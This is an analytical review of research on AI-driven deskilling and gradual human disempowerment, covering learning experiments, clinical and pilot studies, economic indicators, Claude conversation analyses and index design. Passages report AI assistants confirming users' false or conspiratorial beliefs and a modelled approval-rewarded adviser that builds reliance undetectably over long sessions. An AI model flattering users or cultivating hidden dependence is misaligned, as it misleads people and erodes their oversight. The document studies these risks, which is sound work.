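*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) separates two effects that these studies can confuse. The first, tool-removal cost, is the immediate difference between what people achieve with AI and without it. For example, people work more slowly without a calculator even if their arithmetic has not declined. The second is a change in the people themselves. To detect it, researchers have to compare people who practised with AI to people who practised without it, later, when neither group has AI. Even then, a lower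 score among the AI users may mean that they learned less rather than that they lost a skill.

### Students practising with GPT-4

The best-known experiment is by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutor version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, or without AI. In an early version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the researchers reported that practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutor largely avoided this loss but produced no exam gain comparable to the gain in practice, so practice scores were a poor guide to what students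 had learned.

*The enrichment paradox*, the model of skill and delegation, treats the 17% loss as forgetting over four sessions, which gives a rate of 0.047 per session. But according to *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), the loss appeared within the same 90-minute session as the practice. If the loss took one session, the rate would be about 0.19. Neither figure is really a forgetting rate, because the students were compared with others who were learning the material at the time. *The enrichment paradox* also describes students who kept practising as having "recovered fully", but these were the students with the tutor, who had no large loss to recover from.

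### Experiments that found harm, and others that found gains

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments with 1,222 people for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In each experiment, half or slightly more of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, and it had been given the answers in advance. The researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems.

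| Experiment | Solved after losing AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, because the AI could solve the problems for people who were bad at fractions. In the second experiment, they screened everyone before the AI appeared. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping could no longer be distinguished from chance.

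People who had just received instant answers were probably less willing to work for the next ones, particularly as their pay didn't depend on it. This is a better explanation than that they forgot how to do fractions within fifteen minutes. This reluctance could matter a great deal if it lasted, but Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately after removing the AI.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. Most AI users had used it mainly to explain things. The 9% who mainly had it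 do the work submitted better essays at first, but lost that advantage when they wrote without AI a week later.

Results for adults at work are also mixed. A randomised experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) tested people without AI straight after they finished a task. It found no harm from having used AI, and less educated participants who had used it scored modestly higher. The questions concerned the task they had just done, so the experiment can't show whether they gained a lasting skill. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial in which a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In another trial they cite, software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a test taken without AI. The effect seems to depend heavily on whether the AI replaces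 the part of the work that people learn from.

### Doctors looking for adenomas

Experienced professionals are a better test of lost skill because they had the skill to begin with. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 they performed without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on lost skill.

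A randomised trial would have introduced AI in some centres and compared them with the rest over the same months. Any other changes, such as in the season, the workload or the kind of patient, would then have affected both groups. In a before-and-after comparison, these changes are mixed up with the effect of AI. Detection rates can differ widely between kinds of patient. In Norwegian data, doctors found a sizeable polyp in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer but in only 30% of those who came with symptoms. Still, at those rates, more than a fifth of all patients would have to shift from the first group to the second to lower detection by six points. The Polish decline also remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, so it deserves to be taken seriously.

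The doctors in Budzyń's study were still using AI for other patients, so they had not lost it. The Norwegian data come from a study that did take AI away, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

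| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain almost disappears once the analysis adjusts for which doctors performed the procedures, as three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the final phase. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so they don't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in the Polish study. AI had not improved these doctors' detection, so they may never have relied on it much.

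Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss could fade once AI is gone. Their own data might help to test this if they compared each doctor's first procedures without AI to later ones. The comparison might show a brief dip that an average over months would hide.

### The pilots behind a much-used figure

People worried that automation weakens skills long before chatbots, and airline pilots are the usual example. *The enrichment paradox* reports that 38–44% of pilots failed basic awareness tasks after long use of autopilots. It takes the 38% figure from Casner and Schooler's *Thoughts in Flight* (2014) and uses it to estimate how fast pilots lose skill.

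Casner and Schooler had 18 pilots fly a simulated Boeing 747 into New York and asked them every two minutes what they were thinking about. When the flight was going to plan, 21% of the answers were unrelated to the flight. The pilots used automation throughout, so the experiment couldn't measure how well they would have flown without it.

The percentages match those in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), which reports a different experiment from the same year. Sixteen pilots had to navigate without their flight computer. Seven (44%) misjudged when they had to break off a landing, and six (38%) then flew the wrong heading. These were the two worst results on eight tasks. The average error rate was 19%, and using that average would cut the modellers' estimate of skill loss by more than half. Nobody had tested these pilots on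 the same tasks when their training was fresh, so an unknown share of the errors may have had nothing to do with automation.

A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer did include a baseline. They trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up well, but their ability to remember procedures and keep track of the flight had deteriorated. Casner and colleagues found the same division, and in their study the pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. Mental skills do seem to need more practice than manual ones, but we can't tell from these experiments how much more, or whether there is a point at which skills decline suddenly.

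### How often professionals overrule a wrong machine

Casner and colleagues also made each pilot's altimeter lag and secretly disabled the system that would normally warn about it. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, and other altimeters in the cockpit were working, but 12 pilots still followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude.

Doctors also often accept wrong advice from AI. *The enrichment paradox* cites a study in which 42% of non-expert physicians accepted incorrect AI diagnoses. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time when the rating was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

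Overruling an AI more often can lead to more mistakes. If an AI is right in 95% of cases, a doctor who always accepts its advice is wrong in 5%. A doctor who catches half of its errors but also rejects 5% of its good advice is wrong in about 7%. Studies of deference therefore need to report both how often people accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice. They would also have to plant errors in the advice given to the same professionals over months or years to show whether deference grows with use and, if so, whether it grows steadily or suddenly.

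### Whether the loss has a threshold

How people use AI clearly matters, but that is a separate matter from whether there is a threshold in how much they use it. In the second fractions experiment, people who asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. But participants chose how to use the AI. People who had access to it and ignored it solved 89%, while the group that never had access solved 77%. Neither group had practised with AI, so the difference must come from who chose to ignore it or from chance.

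Strömberg and colleagues have the best data on longer use. They tracked up to 30 months of exam results for 26,811 secondary-school students in a Chinese county, where AI use grew from almost nothing to about 80%. They compared score changes between students who had started using AI and students who never did. Homework scores rose by 18%, but scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months and then levelled off. Losses on the high school and college entrance exams took about two years to reach their full size, 24% and 18% respectively. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little.

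Students were not randomly assigned to start using AI, so some may have taken it up because they were already losing interest in school. If the estimates are right, most of the harm is delayed, and an experiment lasting an afternoon would miss it. The estimates don't show whether there was a tipping point, because a loss that grows and then levels off could be a smooth move to a lower level of skill or the end of a collapse. The effect of five months of AI use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, which suggests that students or teachers were adapting and is some evidence against a loss that feeds on itself.

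To distinguish a lasting loss from a temporary one, researchers need to know what happens after people stop.

| Study | Time with AI | Tests without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Under 15 minutes | Immediately |
| Bastani and colleagues | Sessions of up to 90 minutes | In the same session |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately and a week later |
| Budzyń and colleagues | 3 months | During the same months, while AI use continued |
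| Pedersen and colleagues | Several months | Over the following months, reported as one average |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Up to 30 months | Monthly and at entrance exams, while AI use continued |

None of these studies tracks recovery after long use, so there is no good evidence yet on whether recovery is slower or incomplete after longer use.

A single test can't settle either question, because the same low score can come before a quick recovery, a slow one or none. Suppose a translator scores 80 before using AI and 60 on the day after losing it. She might return to 80 within a week, once she has got over the interruption, or she might need a year of practice, or she might stay at 60 for good.

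Slow recovery after heavy AI use would not prove that a tipping point exists. Under the capability equation in *The enrichment paradox*, everyone eventually recovers once AI is gone, but people who have lost more capability take longer. At the baseline learning rate, capability takes about 9 time units to reach 0.7 from 0.6, 33 from 0.3 and 59 from 0.1.

Researchers can observe a point of no return only while AI remains available, because permanently removing AI also removes the condition that might trap people. They could give people with different levels of skill and reliance the same free access to AI, which would be equivalent to starting yeast populations at different densities. They could then see whether people separate into a group that goes back to doing its own work and a group that delegates everything.

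### An experiment that could find one

Suppose researchers recruit 1,200 trainee translators and test them several times without AI. They then randomly assign the trainees to six groups of 200, which can use AI for at most 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their work. Within each group, a quarter lose access after one month, a quarter after three, and the rest after six or twelve. Everyone takes new unaided tests on the same dates, including a day, a week, a month and six months after each withdrawal. Finally, everyone gets unrestricted access, and the researchers record how much work people choose to do themselves.

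With 200 people at each level, the standard error of the difference between neighbouring levels would be about 0.1 standard deviations, so a sudden drop of 0.3 standard deviations would be easy to detect. Liu and colleagues recruited about the same total number of people. Keeping participants for two years would be much harder than recruiting them, and if those who struggled most without AI dropped out, recovery would look better than it was.

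A smooth process would produce a steady decline from one level of use to the next. A threshold would produce little change at first and then a sharp drop, and perhaps some people would recover while others at the same level of use would not. The researchers would have to look at individual records as well as averages, because the average could fall in a straight line even if each person had a sharp drop at a different level of use between 20% and 80%.

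Researchers can also randomly vary the price of AI help, as in the logic puzzle experiment described in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). People who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, but weaker players may have asked more often. Comparing everyone offered cheap help with everyone offered expensive help avoids this problem.

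Tests also provide practice, so a heavily tested group might recover because of the testing. Trattner's protocol therefore specifies how and how often researchers test people, and includes a group that does no additional practice. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, found over seven weeks that how well students retained what they learned depended on how their later practice was organised. In the translators' experiment, some people should take only the final test.

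### Individual skill and collective influence

People can lose a skill without losing influence over society, so Liu and colleagues go too far when they present their results as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment. Most people can no longer navigate by the stars or shoe a horse, but this hasn't reduced their say over their governments. A country's translators could all become worse at translating without losing any power to vote, strike or decide what AI may be used for.

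Groups can also be more capable than their members. Suppose ten officials independently check an AI system's plan, and each has a 30% chance of spotting a serious flaw. The chance that at least one spots it is 97%. If their skills decline and each has only a 20% chance, the group's chance is still 89%. But if all ten rely on the same AI to check the plan, they may all miss the same flaw, leaving the group little better than one person. A study that tests officials individually would measure the drop from 30% to 20% but could miss the loss of independence, which reduces the group's chance more.

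Officials who spot a flaw in a ministry's plan have influence only if the ministry then changes the plan. An experiment on influence would therefore have to study whole organisations and measure whether staff objections still change decisions and whether staff can take work back from AI when they want to.

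## Indicators from the economy, government and AI use

An indicator of human influence has to measure whether people can still change the result of AI's work, but most published figures on AI measure only how much work it does. Moon and Boudreaux noted in April 2026 that no widely accepted metrics existed for tracking the erosion of human agency. Researchers have proposed some metrics, and a few official statistics and company records come close to measuring the same things.

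### The metrics that Kulveit and colleagues proposed

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they propose tracking how much widely consumed content is still made by people. For the state, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation and AI's role in law and security. The nearest existing figures come from statistical agencies, the US government's list of its own uses of AI, and companies such as the music streaming service Deezer.

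| Proposed metric | Nearest figure | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | Labour's share of US business output, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics: 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026 | The rest goes to owners of all kinds of capital, not only AI |
| Corporate decisions that AI mainly makes | US firms using AI to produce goods or services, from the Census Bureau: about a tenth in autumn 2025 | A firm can use AI without letting it decide anything |
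| Unsupervised AI spending | Companies' internal records, which they rarely publish | "Unsupervised" has no agreed meaning |
| Human share of widely consumed content | AI-made tracks on Deezer in November 2025: about 34% of daily uploads but 0.5% of streams | Covers one service and relies on software that detects AI music |
| Complexity of legislation | Counts of pages, or of words such as "must" | A long law can be clear and a short one obscure |
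| AI's role in law and security | The US government's inventory for 2024: more than 1,700 uses | Leaves out defence and intelligence |

Even a perfectly accurate figure for AI's share of GDP could understate how much of the work AI does, because GDP values work at its price. If AI did 90% of an economy's tasks at a hundredth of the price people charge per task, it would account for only about 8% of total spending. As AI became cheaper, its measured share could shrink even while people did less of the work.

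Any count of corporate decisions depends on what qualifies as a decision. Job applicants now use ChatGPT to write applications that employers screen with AI, according to an article cited in *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, a digest by one of Kulveit's coauthors. If AI rejects 980 of 1,000 applicants and a manager hires one of the remaining 20, the manager made the only hiring decision, but AI decided the outcome for 98% of the applicants.

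A company that gives an AI system a monthly advertising budget supervises the total but not the individual purchases. A more useful figure than the budget would be how much the system could spend before anyone could stop it.

The Deezer figures show why Kulveit and colleagues specify widely consumed content. AI-generated tracks made up a third of new uploads, but people rarely listened to those tracks. The share of streams is an incomplete measure too, because human-made music could keep nearly 100% of streams while an algorithm chose what everyone heard.

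The complexity of legislation is meant to indicate whether people can still understand the law. AI could make it a less reliable indicator, because citizens could use AI to understand a thousand-page act, or a government could administer a one-page act through a model that nobody understands.

Counts of AI in government can overstate or understate its role. The roundup reports that Albania appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister. Diella had mainly helped citizens use online services, and the government hoped to give it more responsibility for public procurement over time, so it became a minister before it had most of the intended power. The roundup also reports that British members of parliament use ChatGPT to write speeches. A list of AI officials would omit this use, although it may affect what is said in parliament more than Diella does.

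### The US labour share

The labour share has the longest official record of any of these figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put it at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The series covers only businesses outside farming, so it isn't comparable to the share of roughly 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite for the United States.

Earlier releases gave lower figures. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) reported a first estimate of 52.9% for the second quarter, and UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026), which retells a Fortune report, gave a slightly lower one. A later reading of 53.0% can be a record low only if the bureau has since raised the second-quarter figure. The bureau had also revised a record low upward a few months earlier. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported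 a record low of 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, but after the revision, Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* reported a new record low of 54.1%.

| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 53.8% | At least 54.1% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 54.1% | 53.7%, then 53.6% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.9% | 52.8%, then at least 53.0% |
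| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% | – |

The decline is real, because the latest figure is 2.6 points below the average for the 2020s and the known revisions are around half a point or less. But revisions of that size can hide a change in direction from one quarter to the next, or create a false one, so the series is a poor guide to whether the decline has recently sped up.

AI's part in the decline is disputed. The share has been falling for decades, and Daily Sabah attributes this mainly to weaker unions and to manufacturing moving abroad, describing AI as only a potential recent factor. Joseph McCartin, a labour historian, also blames the decline of unions. The economist Raymond Robertson points to income shifting towards capital and to automation displacing some workers. The share jumped in 2020 during the pandemic, so part of the recent fall may be a return from an unusual peak.

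Productivity figures don't show on their own whether AI is lowering labour's share of income. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), output per hour grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, and hourly pay grew by 1.0% after inflation. If the same price index applied to both, that gap would lower the labour share by about 0.6 percentage points. AI could cause such a gap by letting firms produce more without paying more, but so could weak bargaining power, even without new technology. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) described the productivity growth earlier in the year as a recovery from the slump that followed the hiring surge of 2022.

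Stronger evidence would show the labour share falling most where AI does the most work. The closest study so far, by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found that employment had dropped among young people in jobs where AI tends to replace workers rather than assist them. They checked other explanations, including remote work and the pandemic, but did not claim to have proved that AI was the cause. Such a drop would barely change the labour share. If young people in these jobs earned 1% of all wages and lost a fifth of those wages, the share would fall by about 0.1 percentage points, well within the usual revisions.

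A stable labour share would be only weakly reassuring. The measure combines the pay of chief executives and star engineers with that of cleaners and clerks, and in some economic models it stays high until shortly before wages collapse.

### Delegation in the AI companies' own data

Surveys and usage records track delegation more directly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) states some of its forecasts as multiples of current levels. These imply that AI assisted with roughly 4.5% of US work hours in 2025 and that about 6% of adults used it daily for companionship. The assistance at work could range from correcting a sentence to writing a whole report.

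To separate these cases, Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with its Claude models into automation, where people hand over a task, and augmentation, where they work on it with the AI or learn from it. On Claude's consumer service, automation accounted for 49% of conversations in August 2025 and augmentation for 47%. By November, automation had fallen to 45% and augmentation had risen to 52%. A conclusion drawn from the August figures, that people had begun to hand over more tasks than they shared, would no longer have held in November.

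Business customers who connect Claude to their own software use it very differently, and about three quarters of that use was automation in 2025, so the balance for a whole economy depends on how much weight each group gets. All such company reports deserve some suspicion, according to the roundup, because companies have an incentive to adjust the boundaries between categories. OpenAI, for example, put relationships and personal reflection in the same top-level category as games and role-play. Usage reports may also leave out business customers, whose contracts protect their data.

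In November 2026, OpenAI reported on research tasks that its staff had delegated to AI agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that the agents completed 46% of these tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. These figures don't show who chose the tasks or who could reject the results. If agents began to set the research agenda, researchers would lose much of their influence, but the completion rate might not change. The rate could even fall as delegation grew, because people tend to give harder work to agents that have done well.

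### What 1.5 million conversations showed

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, looked for signs of disempowerment in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had worked on the original paper about gradual disempowerment.

The study defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. One of its examples is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead the person to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland, or press them into thinking that economic needs should come before the environment. It might also draft a public comment that misstates their position, which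 would slightly reduce their political influence because officials would receive an opinion the person doesn't hold.

Transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each of the three kinds of distortion. For distorted actions, asking the AI whether to send a message now would count as mild, and handing it many decisions across different parts of life would count as severe. Opus 4.5 also rated four factors that might make disempowerment more likely: vulnerability, emotional attachment, dependence on the AI, and treating it as an authority.

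| What the classifier found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% for each |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | About 0.3% |
| Signs that the user had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had actually taken actions they regretted or found inauthentic | 0.018% |

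Moderate and severe cases together were much more common in personal conversations, making up about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. In the typical belief case, the user looked for confirmation and the AI gave it, for instance by agreeing that ordinary technical glitches proved a conspiracy. In the typical action case, people asked for complete messages to partners or relatives and appeared to send them unchanged, and some came back to say that the message "wasn't me".

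Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The exact number depends on the classifier, Opus. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it as long as severe cases were rare. If Opus wrongly rated 0.04% of conversations as severe, more than half of the reported cases of severe belief distortion would be false alarms.

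Other errors make the estimates too low. The first screening missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and the researchers couldn't follow users from one conversation to the next. Someone who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it again would not appear among the actual cases. The researchers present their results as a broad picture rather than precise rates.

Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations long enough to study a trend, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

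The researchers could not determine why the rates rose. Anthropic had released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, shortly before the sharpest rise, but the increase was spread over several months. More of the rated conversations were about personal topics, but the rates also rose within those topics. Signs of vulnerability also increased substantially, perhaps because users were more willing to confide in Claude or because different people were giving ratings.

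A change in who gives ratings could produce the whole trend. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, 50 of which have disempowerment potential. If better models then lead users to rate half as many of the other conversations, the share rises from 5% to 9.5% with no change in how anyone uses AI. A random sample of all conversations, rated in the same way each year, would avoid this problem. The December 2025 sample could be the first in such a series. Other companies could start their own, since the researchers have published their classifier's instructions.

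User satisfaction would be a misleading substitute. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. They also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had actually come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Ratings were well below average only where users showed signs of acting or judging against their own values, and many of those users had expressed regret.

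These conversations could plausibly affect society's institutions, but no one has measured whether they do. Sharma and colleagues expect workers to compete first with teams of people and AI, and only later with AI alone. If these teams outperform people working without AI but produce work that reflects their members' values less faithfully, more of the economy and culture could drift away from what people want. Testing this would require comparing what the teams produce with what their members say they want, which can't be done from chat transcripts alone.

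### Why adoption is not disempowerment

The central objection to most of the figures above, including the labour share, is that people can delegate a great deal to AI and still keep control. The town with the AI bus planner would score high on any measure of AI use in local government, yet its residents can still get the routes changed. Similarly, people could in principle govern an economy in which machines earn most of the income.

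The Claude data support the objection. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, and less than 1% of those had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Total use would therefore mostly track the use that seems least disempowering. But this result partly follows from the definitions, because the classifier's instructions treat help with technical tasks as harmless. Programmers could gradually lose control of a bank's software without any single conversation looking worrying.

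*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who prompts an image generator and picks the best result. Both use tools, but the artist has more control over what appears. In the discussion of the post, one participant compared empowering technology to a piano, which lets a composer create music that would be very hard to work out with the voice alone. Even a powerful tool, such as a remote control for the universe, would give its owner little power if its buttons were unlabelled.

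Adoption figures measure exposure to AI. AI that a ministry doesn't use can't displace its officials' judgement, although it can affect them through suppliers, lobbyists and rival states that use it. Rapid adoption in a particular place is a good reason to test whether people have lost influence there.

### Testing whether people still steer

Interviews are the simplest addition to usage figures. They can show whether a programmer who accepts AI code chose its design or merely approved it. People can also report whether they feel in control, but the favourable ratings for distorting conversations show that such reports can be unreliable. David Duvenaud, a coauthor of both studies, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that politicians who rely on AI may at first make citizens feel better represented. People could then report having more influence just as their actual influence begins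 to decline.

Researchers could instead ask people to predict what a system will do before it acts. If officials can't predict which applicants their software will reject, they have little basis for correcting it. Accurate predictions don't prove control, though, because people can often predict actions they have no power to change.

Logs can show how often people override AI and how much time they have to review its recommendations. An official who must approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has an average of at most 72 seconds for each. This limits how carefully the official can check them, and it can be calculated before anyone examines the quality of the decisions.

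Override rates are easier to interpret alongside tests with planted errors. But a participant in the discussion of *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* pointed out that such tests tend to cover the easiest errors to anticipate. They can also miss officials who recognise a problem but don't act because they fear liability, or who act too late.

The test therefore has to continue until it is clear whether the outcome will change. Suppose a benefits agency submits 200 valid test objections to its AI-assisted decisions every year, without telling staff which ones are tests. If 180 lead to a correction in the first year and 120 in the third, people have lost influence over the agency, even if its use of AI and its override rate have stayed the same. With 200 objections a year, a fall from 90% to 60% would be clear, but a fall to 85% could easily be chance. The agency could also ask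 staff to take over a sample of the AI's work for a week to find out whether they can still do it.

Testing once is not enough, because people's reliance on an AI system can grow with use. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* models reliance as the share of a person's behaviour that follows the adviser. Each round of advice adds to this share, and some of the existing reliance fades. If each round converts 5% of the person's remaining independence into reliance, and 5% of existing reliance fades, reliance is 5% after one round and 33% after ten, and it approaches 50%. A test run only when the system was new would therefore miss nearly all of the eventual reliance.

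Short tests can miss the problem. In one of the paper's examples, an adviser rewarded for approval gains from building reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen. Such an adviser can also build reliance while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway, in which case checking each piece of advice would reveal nothing wrong.

Companies could build some of this measurement into ordinary work. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell recommends "strategic friction", which keeps people involved at fixed steps of an automated process to preserve their skills and draw their attention to critical problems. These steps would also create a regular record of what people noticed and changed, but only if the company gave them enough time and authority to do more than click "approve".

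### The planned Gradual Disempowerment Index

Duvenaud also said in the interview that another of his coauthors, Deger Turan, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Turan is the chief executive of Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The index was not among the three indexes listed on Metaculus's website in July 2026.

The three that Metaculus did list cover related subjects. The AI Diffusion Index, which Metaculus announced in July 2025, has 21 questions about how quickly society adopts AI. A question from the same project, *What percentage of workers will report that they use AI daily*, had attracted only 12 forecasters. A second index has eight questions about readiness for artificial general intelligence in 2030.

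The third, on threats to US democracy, comes closer to measuring influence. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* cites, as an example, a question on whether a party will keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election. That would directly reduce what voters can decide. But the government could stop depending on its citizens even if they kept all the rights the index covers, so it could miss much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

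*The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes tracking how much power different organisations have over the development of AI. This would help show which humans have influence, since a single score for human influence doesn't. An unofficial website, *Tracking AI Influence*, gathers measures of AI's influence over the economy, culture and the state. AI and human influence can both increase at once, so a rise in these measures doesn't necessarily mean that humans have lost influence.

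Duvenaud considers these ideas very hard to turn into measurements, because someone has to define what a group wants and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose 60% of the town's residents want a bus to the hospital and the AI plans one. Their wishes may have caused the decision, or the AI may have planned the route from traffic data without considering them. High agreement between public opinion and policy would appear in both cases. Testing whether the plan changes when the residents change their minds would be more informative.

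### How an average can hide a collapse

An index that averages several areas can also hide a large loss in one of them. Suppose human influence over the economy, government, culture and security is scored from 0 to 1, and each area starts at 0.7. Some years later the scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The average is still 0.7, although people have lost most of their influence over the police and the army. If security followed the toy equation at a pressure of 0.21, its point of no return would be 0.3, so human influence over it would already be falling on its own.

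Other ways of combining the scores react more strongly to a single low value.

| Summary | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean (the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together) | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Lowest score | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The lowest score gives the clearest warning but also the most false alarms. If every true score is 0.7 and each measurement has a standard error of 0.1, the lowest of four readings will average about 0.6. The lowest of twenty separate indicators will average about 0.5, even though the true scores have not changed.

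The more questions an average includes, the less any one of them affects it. Astral Codex Ten counted 153 questions in the democracy index and reported a 3.5% chance that a party would keep an opponent off a ballot. If all the questions had equal weight and forecasters raised that chance to 50%, the average would rise by only 0.3 percentage points. OpenAI's 46% has the same weakness, since its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs but only 25% of those involving writing code to serve models.

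Weights can't fully solve this, because nobody knows how much influence over culture would make up for losing influence over the army, or whether any amount would. Publishing the scores separately would avoid having to decide. It would also let researchers see whether a fall in one system's score comes before falls in the others, as we would expect if losses spread between systems.

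## Expert forecasts and the problem of scoring them

Indicators measure how much influence people have now, but a society that wants to act before a point of no return also needs some idea of how likely it is to reach one. Nobody has seen a society reach such a point, so forecasters have no past cases to count and must combine separate judgements. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that human influence falls sharply by 2060, a 30% chance that such a fall crosses a tipping point, and a 50% chance that the loss then proves hard to reverse. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 9% chance that all three happen. If each probability were a third lower, the result would be under 3%, and if each were a third higher, it would be 21%. The calculation also leaves out lasting losses that involve no tipping point.

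### Forecasts of lost influence

Pew Research Center and Elon University ran the earliest large survey on the subject in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. They asked experts whether designers of AI systems would, by 2035, let people "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" relevant to their lives. Pew's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023) reports that 56% of the 540 respondents answered no and 44% yes. Pew calls the sample nonscientific, so the result describes only the people who replied. Some of those who answered yes may have stated a hope rather than a forecast, since Elon University's *Anonymous Responses* (2023) describes the 44% as people who "hope or expect" that outcome.

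One anonymous respondent suggested that people could stay in control but that their control would no longer matter, because the machine's recommendations would be so good that overruling them would usually make things worse. In a later survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), experts worried most about the loss of human agency, but a ranking of worries can't be checked against later events the way a probability can.

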